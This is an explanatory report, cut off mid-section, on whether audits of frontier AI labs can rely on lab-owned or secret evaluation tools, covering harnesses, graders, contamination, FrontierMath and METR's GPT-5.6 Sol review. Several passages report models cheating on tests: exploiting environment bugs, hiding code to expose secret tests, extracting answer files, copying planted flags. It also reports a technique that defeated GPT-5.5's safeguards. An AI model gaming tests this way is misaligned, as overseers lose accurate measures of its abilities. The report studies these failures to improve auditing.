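# Can Independent Audits of AI Labs Rely on Proprietary Evaluation Tools?

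## What an AI audit is and which tools it depends on

An AI audit is an outside check on whether an AI company's systems and practices are as safe as the company says and meet stated standards. The auditor has access to information that the public does not. This report concerns audits of frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about the science of testing and the independence of the testers.

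Much of the evidence in an audit comes from testing the models, which requires software to run them, questions to put to them and a way of marking the answers. Some of these tools belong to the lab under audit, and others belong to private organisations that keep them confidential. An auditor with no ties to a lab may therefore reach a finding using tools that the lab wrote or that nobody else can inspect.

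### Audit, verification and evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definitions. The proposal has 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that test models. It defines verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a lab's figure for the computing power it used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, a third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a lab's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

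Most people in the field use "evaluation" more narrowly, for a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word this way and reserves "assessment" for the broader judgment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. A developer can fail an audit even if its model does well on every evaluation, for example because the model is easy to steal or because staff use a more dangerous version internally.

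An audit is more trustworthy when the auditor takes less on faith. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and accepts the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 takes months and adds internal records, staff interviews and a re-run of some of the lab's own tests, though the auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern. AAL-4 adds continuous checks, including checks on the computing hardware, that could expose deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and judged AAL-4 infeasible.

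### Who carries out the tests

Six organisations outside the labs come up repeatedly:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models complete long tasks on their own, including AI research.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend.
- Transluce is an independent non-profit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, as Transluce's *Governance* page sets out.
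- SecureBio is a biosecurity non-profit that tests whether models could help someone to cause a biological disaster.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and, according to DSIT (2025), its parent department, coordinates an international network of public evaluators.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and drafts testing guidance within NIST, the federal standards agency.

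These organisations mostly work from outside the labs, although in 2026 some labs began to plan for evaluators on the inside. OpenAI's plan is a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had offered.

Some audit work involves no testing. Buck, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research who posts under that name, separates generating facts from analysing existing evidence, and finds it odd that proposals such as that of Brundage and colleagues combine the two, since they require different skills. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of analysis. By reading alone, METR could establish that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, and that the lab therefore based its conclusion mainly on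 a survey of 16 of its own staff. Proprietary tools matter most to the people who generate facts, and affect analysts indirectly, through the numbers they read.

### One evaluation from start to finish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from CAISI that divides an evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. An invented case shows how much can change during these stages. A lab called Larkfield is about to release a model that it claims cannot reliably break into computer networks. Larkfield's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves at least half of 50 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model must get into a practice network and bring back a hidden string of text. Larkfield hires an outside evaluator to run the exercises.

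The evaluator first needs access to the model. Larkfield opens an API, an interface through which the evaluator's software can send requests, to the version it plans to release. That version refuses 12 of the exercises and solves 14, a score of 28 per cent. Larkfield then provides a version without the training that produces refusals, and this one solves 20, or 40 per cent. Both scores are correct, but the lower one describes what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is closer to what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores in case they are testing a degraded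 copy.

The evaluator connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and limits and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness that runs the test from the one that lets a model act as an agent, calling tools and working through many steps, but the same word commonly covers both. The evaluator's first harness discards old text once the record grows long, so the model loses passwords it found an hour earlier. A second harness condenses the old text instead, which is called compaction, and allows more steps. The score rises to 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent, which puts Larkfield over its own threshold. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on cyber exercises when the harness used compaction.

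Next the evaluator inspects the test set. Four exercises have published solutions that were probably in the model's training data, and the model solved all four. Two others lack a file needed to solve them. Removing the six leaves 23 successes out of 44, or 52 per cent. A larger doubt is whether the exercises as a group test the right skill. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop frontier models, gives the example of reviewers who check whether hacking competitions test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. If Larkfield's exercises are mostly puzzles, the score will be a poor guide to break-ins even if every faulty exercise is fixed.

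A grader then determines which attempts pass. Here the grader is a short program that looks for the hidden string. Such programs are fast and give the same result every time, but this one cannot detect how the model obtained the string. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that in three cases the model copied it from a file someone had left in the practice network. Those passes become failures, and the score falls to 20 out of 44, or 45 per cent, back under the threshold. OpenAI reports that METR had the same problem with GPT-5.4. The first estimate was that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. This dropped to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. For open-ended answers, the grader is often another AI model with a written marking scheme, and the International Network recommends comparing its marks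 with human judgments on a representative sample.

Calculating the score looks like the mechanical part. So far the model has had one attempt at each exercise. Suppose it gets three. It solves 26 of the 44 exercises at least once (59 per cent) and 12 of them every time (27 per cent). Anthropic gives the standard names for these measures: pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

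pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p at 75 per cent and three attempts, the model has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once and a 42 per cent chance of succeeding every time. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the first figure, and a business that wants a dependable product cares about the second. It is unclear which measure applies to Larkfield's claim that its model cannot "reliably" break in. The sample of 44 exercises is also small. At a score of around 45 per cent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 31 to 60 per cent, so the evaluator cannot say with confidence which side of the threshold the model is on.

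In the last step, the evaluator writes the report. The evaluator could report only that the model scored 45 per cent, below Larkfield's threshold, or could also include the refusals, both harnesses, the six discarded exercises, the three disqualified passes and the results of repeated attempts. Only readers of the fuller version would learn that defensible choices gave scores from 27 to 59 per cent. Nobody falsified anything in this example, but control over almost any one of the steps would have been enough to change the result.

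### Who owns the parts, and who can see them

The word "proprietary" runs together two properties of a tool. Ownership determines who can change the tool, license it or withdraw it. Secrecy determines who can look at it. OpenAI owns Codex CLI, a harness for coding agents, and has made its source code public. The reverse arrangement exists too. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* is a government programme that tests models on data it keeps sealed off from their developers, and Defense One (2026) reports that NIST will supply the metrics and scoring as well. (AITE starts with image analysis in fields such as genomics, so it illustrates the arrangement and has little to do with dangerous capabilities.)

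There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. A model cannot train on questions that its developer has never seen, and in biosecurity the answer key itself may be dangerous. But secrecy also keeps readers from checking the evidence, and assessors can withhold it as well as labs. Buck distinguishes reports that rest on the company's undisclosed facts from reports that rest on the assessor's, and places the dangerous-capability tests of both METR, a private organization, and the UK AISI, a public body, in the second group.

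The table groups real examples by owner. Several come from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic described the model and its testing. The table leaves out the formula for the score because anyone who has seen a formula can copy it.

| Part | The lab | A private evaluator or vendor | A public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | OpenAI, which gives METR and Apollo Research records of its models' reasoning | Cloud companies that host a lab's model, as Amazon does with Claude | None for a closed model; a public body can host a model whose weights anyone may download |
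| Harness | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Vivaria (METR) | Inspect (UK AISI) |
| Test set | Anthropic's two internal AI research suites; OpenAI's cyber ranges | METR's time-horizon tasks | The sealed data in NIST's AITE |
| Grader | The grading prompt that Anthropic printed for one search test, BrowseComp-Plus | METR's human review of GPT-5.4's successes | The common scoring in NIST's AITE |
| Report | The Claude Opus 4.5 system card | METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese lab DeepSeek |

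A single evaluation usually draws on more than one column. METR uses its own tasks and scoring to measure how long a task a model can complete, but it moved these measurements from Vivaria to the government-built Inspect and, as OpenAI notes, re-evaluated models after the change. The lab still provides access to closed models. Calling the whole evaluation "proprietary" or "independent" therefore obscures which part matters for a given dispute.

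### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

Whether a lab's own tools are a problem depends on what an outside assessor is there to do. The Frontier Model Forum names three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider reviews the lab's own tests and conclusions. That can mean re-running the tests, judging whether their design makes sense, or checking the argument from the results to the claim of safety. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed the Anthropic risk report. Lab-supplied tools suit it well because the lab's method is under review. To repeat a result, the outsider needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts, the marking rules and the same harness, since a different harness would make it a different experiment. An evaluator who re-ran Larkfield's release version in the first harness should get about 28 per cent again.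 This would confirm that Larkfield had reported its test honestly, but it would not reveal that another setup yields 54 per cent.

In a robustness assessment, also called an independent-method assessment, the outsider runs a fresh test with "methods developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". The Frontier Model Forum points out that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Lab-supplied tools undercut that confidence. If Larkfield and its evaluator share a harness that loses passwords, the same flaw will make both underestimate the model, and their agreement will wrongly look like corroboration.

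A serious argument for using a lab's own harness is that the lab often knows best how to get strong performance out of its model, and an outsider with a weak harness may give false reassurance about the model's capabilities. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for asking evaluators to run at least a baseline of their capability tests on its models through its Codex harness. That seems sensible as a minimum alongside the evaluator's own setup, but not if the lab's harness were the only one used.

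Auditors can use a lab's tool in an independent method. When the UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build a custom attack harness and found a single technique that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request in the test. This result is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but because OpenAI supplied the requests, it is weaker evidence about misuse that OpenAI had not thought to include.

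Supplementation gives a lab extra help, such as biosecurity specialists to design a test its own staff could not write, or more people during a busy period. This can substantially improve the lab's internal work, but the Frontier Model Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so it should not count as an independent check on them.

### Four tests of credibility

For any tool in an audit, whoever owns it, four questions bear on how much weight its results deserve:

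1. Could the audited lab have influenced the tool?
2. Does the tool measure what its makers say it measures?
3. Can someone else repeat the result?
4. Can a reader learn enough to dispute it?

A lab can influence an audit's result without tampering, by choosing the topics, seeing the questions early or controlling when the findings come out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay for repairs is reasonable when the finding is a working attack, but it also gives the lab some control over when the findings are published. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments in which the lab can neither observe nor influence the tests. They also want labs to commit not to train on the questions without the auditor's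 consent.

An independent tool can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The International Network advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they test for it, and to explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to it. That explanation is hard for outsiders to check when the tasks are secret, because they must judge the tasks from a description.

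Repeating an evaluation requires detailed records and sufficient access. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the code version and every setting. Brundage and colleagues likewise want other auditors to be able to reproduce the key steps if they have the unredacted report and the same access, but they make an exception for techniques unique to the original auditor. Their lowest assurance level also relies on private test suites. Their proposal therefore allows tools that a second auditor could not use, even though it calls for much stricter auditing.

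To dispute a result, a critic needs information about the test's purpose and method but, unlike someone repeating the test, doesn't need access to the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls on evaluators to state why they built a test, which risks or opportunities it concerns and in what contexts the results hold. How much more they should disclose is unsettled. Participants in a discussion that the AI Security Institute summarised saw a tension between openness about methods and the danger of helping others reproduce a harmful capability.

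Few tools do well on all four counts. Labs cannot see NIST's sealed data, but neither can readers, so they cannot argue that a particular item is wrong. Anyone can read and run Codex CLI, but OpenAI decides what goes into it and has a stake in how OpenAI's own models score. If Larkfield's evaluator published all 50 exercises, critics could find the two broken ones, but the developers of the next model could train it on the other 48.

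## The harness that runs the model through a test

During a test, the harness (called a scaffold in many papers) gives the model its task, runs the commands the model produces, returns the results and determines when the test ends. Whoever builds the harness makes many small choices, most of which can raise or lower a score even when the model stays the same.

### What goes into a harness

A harness runs the model in a loop. In ReAct, a simple design that METR uses for much of its testing, the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. METR's other main harness, Triframe, adds several steps before each action. According to METR (2026), an adviser agent suggests a strategy, several agents propose actions, others compare the proposals, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is a plain loop much like ReAct, while Anthropic's Claude Code can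 also start helper agents to search files or plan. Both companies have tuned these products to their own models and use far longer instructions than METR does.

The wording of those instructions can decide whether good work passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The prompt describes the bug, lists the tools, states the budget and tells the model not to change the project's tests. Without that last instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader runs the original tests.

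The harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs, and used AI models to help search the logs. AssistantBench, a web research test, told models to return a blank if they could not find the information, while the harness told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Models sometimes explained why they were not answering, and lost marks for it. Wording matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting on a set of 198 science questions, one model's average ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be random variation.

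A harness also controls how much earlier text the model can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

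Evaluators also limit how much the model may use, usually by setting a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of long hacking exercises in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the largest budget. But when METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary result barely changed. Evaluators have to check whether a larger budget would still raise the score, because if it would, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

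The amount of computer memory available during a test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, under six settings that ranged from strict limits to none. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same, but removing the limits raised the score by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended memory, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the model succeed with methods that need more memory, such as installing large software packages.

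A low score can look harmless even when an attacker could afford enough attempts to succeed. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If every attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost is c/p. A model that breaks into a network on 2 per cent of attempts, at $50 an attempt, would cost an attacker about $2,500 per break-in, which many attackers could afford.

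A crash counts the same as a wrong answer in the final score unless the evaluator separates them. In Anthropic's first runs, errors in the computing setup ended up to 6 per cent of tasks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found a barrier such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks, though some would have failed regardless. Faults can also give a model too much freedom. OpenAI says the outside tester Irregular misconfigured hacking exercises that it meant to isolate, which let the models reach the public internet.

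Faults like these can go unnoticed without a full log. The harness in the official repository for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included real test items among the worked examples it showed the model. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this through log analysis after they had already paid for runs on the benchmark, and they threw out the results.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". METR reported results from its own ReAct harness and did not publish a score from the Codex harness.

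METR set out to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

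The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Beyond 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model for cheating and puts the estimate far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. All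 three figures also depend on METR having detected the cheating.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence for it came from the lab under evaluation.

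The harness may have contributed to the failure. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, but it published no comparison separating the effect of ReAct's prompts from the model's own tendencies.

In a note on its independence, METR also said that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.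 This is a practical reason for evaluators to use their own harness, because a lab might find it easier to block a score that relied on its confidential setup guide.

METR has since worked on the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its next round of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they don't resolve how to score a run in which the model cheats.

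### How much the harness changes a score

Published comparisons of harnesses on a single model have found differences ranging from undetectable to more than 80 percentage points. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, reports the largest differences in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It first ran GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It then used a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

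| Model and test | Change of setup | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning | Standard harness to provider adapter | 62.7% to 98.6% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, low reasoning | Standard harness to provider adapter | 17.5% to 98.0% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Switch between harnesses | Up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Switch between harnesses | Up to 15% | Epoch AI |
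| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | ReAct to Claude Code | No significant difference | METR |
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | Triframe to Codex | No significant difference | METR |

METR's tests did not show that a lab's own product outperforms an outsider's harness. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. One reason may be that people usually supervise these products as they work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and it did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better. GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, so the comparison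 cannot show how that model would have performed in Codex.

These results fit the idea that a harness greatly affects scores when it takes away something the task requires, such as memory in a long game with unknown rules. The difference in scores between two harnesses that both supply what the task requires can be too small to detect.

Labs also change their own setups, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, before later Anthropic releases used all 500. Some tasks did not run reliably on the labs' systems. Leaving out 23 tasks can change a score by at most 4.6 percentage points, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Changes to the harness can do more. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its own harness, environments and token limits together,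 and scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. (In the same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because of contamination.)

Changing the harness can also change how models rank. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so choosing either harness would have favoured one company.

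Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from the same leaderboard to estimate how far such rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their measure of reliability, R, runs from 0 to 1:

R = V_model / (V_model + V_task/t + V_harness/h + V_rest/(t × h))

V_model is the variation from lasting differences between models. V_task is the variation from models that happen to suit particular tasks, V_harness is the variation from models that happen to suit particular harnesses, and V_rest is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but does not change V_harness/h, so no number of tasks can make up for testing in a single harness.

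The effect was large in practice. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. On Online Mind2Web, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking from 0.148 to only 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are imprecise. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings, which matters for safety audits because a safety threshold depends on the score.

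### Whose harness should an evaluator use?

The argument for using the lab's harness is that the lab knows its own models. OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning across a long conversation, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in OpenAI's products. An outsider might not discover this in the few weeks before a release. OpenAI describes avoidable under-elicitation, in which the setup fails to draw out an ability the model has, as a measurement failure.

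The argument against using a lab's own harness is that the lab chooses the prompts, tools and limits, and can change them between releases. It could tune them to the test or leave out whatever would push the model over a threshold. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks optimising for the benchmark and makes models hard to compare. The lab also wants high scores to show customers and low ones to show that its model needs no extra safeguards, so an auditor cannot assume that any bias runs in one direction.

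Much of the lab's advantage, however, comes from knowledge that it can share. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter ARC Prize used relies on documented features open to any developer. Outsiders can write strong harnesses too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source one, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, against a published 30.16 per cent, though the two figures may not come from the same set of games. An evaluator most needs a full account from the lab of how its model handles memory, tools and long tasks, which the evaluator can then build into a harness it controls.

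One proposal is to run both setups and publish the gap. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* urges METR to do this, but mistakenly assumes that METR had never tested models in Claude Code or Codex. ARC Prize has adopted the practice, and its leaderboard will now show both scores with labels. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Readers who see both scores can tell how much of a score depends on the setup.

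Publishing both scores does not stop people from quoting only the one they prefer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 per cent, the adapter's best result. The Next Web found that many outlets, itself included, had compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's score on the standard harness, 62.7 per cent. An auditor could reduce the problem by requiring the lab to quote its standard and adapter scores together.

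The gap can also mislead if the evaluator takes more care with one harness than the other. In METR's comparison, the scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. If METR had not read the failed runs, it would have blamed Claude Code or Codex for a fault in its own software. Both harnesses need comparable budgets and the same checks for errors and cheating. Even then, a third harness might draw out more of the model's ability. For a safety threshold, evaluators should use the higher credible score as a lower bound on that ability.

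Cost is another obstacle. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 and $17,000 on its two runs of Astra at maximum reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one model on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. But Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, about 83 per cent less than the full set, and would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by running fewer tasks and adding a second harness, at least for ranking models.

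In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, running the model in Codex would probably have produced three more estimates that were just as far apart, because the dispute was over how to count cheating. The run would still have been useful, because METR suspected that prompts affect how often a model cheats. If the model had cheated far less in Codex on the same tasks, that would have been evidence that METR's harness was part of the problem, while a similar rate would have suggested that the cause was the model or the tasks.

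## The test questions and who has seen them

A model that has seen the answers can score well in any harness. Keeping the questions private lowers that risk, but outsiders must then take the evaluator's word that the questions work, the answer key is right and the lab has seen neither.

Scale AI, which labels training data and ranks models on its own tests, keeps its test sets unpublished so that labs cannot train on them, and promises that they "can't be gamed". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this secrecy as a source of risk. It defines a private evaluator as any organisation that hides some or all of its evaluation process. This includes NIST, which seals its test data, as well as Scale.

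### How questions leak

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, usually happens without bad intent. People copy published questions into forums, code repositories and worked solutions, and labs collect that text when they gather training data from the web.

Private questions can leak during the test itself. To test a closed model, an evaluator sends every question to the lab's servers, where the lab may log it. Scale AI therefore limits entries to its rankings from developers who may have seen the questions in their logs. Epoch AI took another precaution with a DeepSeek model whose weights anyone may download. It ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Because of frequent errors there, Epoch AI had to score the model on a sample of 100 problems. Evaluators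 can take the same precaution with a closed model only if a company other than its developer hosts it.

A lab can also benefit from test questions without training on them. If it tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, the questions have influenced the product even though no version learned from them. A model with web search can also find help during the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a research-level problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved it by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

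Evaluators can detect contamination from outside in several ways. One is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file of the test. Nobody would write the sequence by chance, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. A model that can't complete it may still have trained on the questions, because someone who copies a question into a forum rarely copies the string as well. Evaluators can also compare dates, since a model whose training data ends in March cannot have memorised an answer that first appeared in May.

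The most general method is to withhold some questions as a holdout set and compare the model's score on them with its score on questions the developer could have seen. If the model does much better on the exposed questions, the exposure probably raised its score. This method requires no access to the training data, but the two sets must be equally hard and large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

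### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original maths problems Epoch AI collected from expert mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours to solve one, and days for the hardest. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a program can mark them and a model is unlikely to guess them. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when most rival models scored around 2 per cent.

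Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a set of practice problems that its competitors could not obtain without its permission.

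The contract also delayed disclosure. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying, although by Epoch AI's account the contract would have allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not verify the promise or the denial. A written promise would have given Epoch AI a better legal remedy, but it would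 not have helped anyone discover a breach.

Besiroglu also said, prematurely, that a holdout set unseen by OpenAI allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. Epoch AI clarified days later that it was still finalising the set's 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too, and would receive the questions but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this holdout an illusion. He argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them too. He was right that withholding the answers protects a question only until someone works them out. Romer also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. Epoch AI published its assessment three months later, with a score less than half of what OpenAI had reported.

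By early 2026 the holdout contained 73 problems in two parts, and OpenAI had different access to each part. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. The table leaves out the 12 problems that Epoch AI has made public.

| Private FrontierMath problems | Number | Could OpenAI see the questions? | Could OpenAI see the solutions? |
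|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main part | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, holdout | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, main part | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | No | No |

The Tier 4 holdout answers Romer's objection, at least until the first test. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a technical fault prevented the usual testing of GPT-5.2 Pro, so Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The 20 held-out questions therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, and whether they remained unseen depended on what OpenAI does with its logs.

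### Why o3 scored 25 per cent for OpenAI and 10 for Epoch AI

Epoch AI released its own measurement of o3 on 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10 per cent of the problems, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, pointed out that both the model and the test had changed since OpenAI's announcement.

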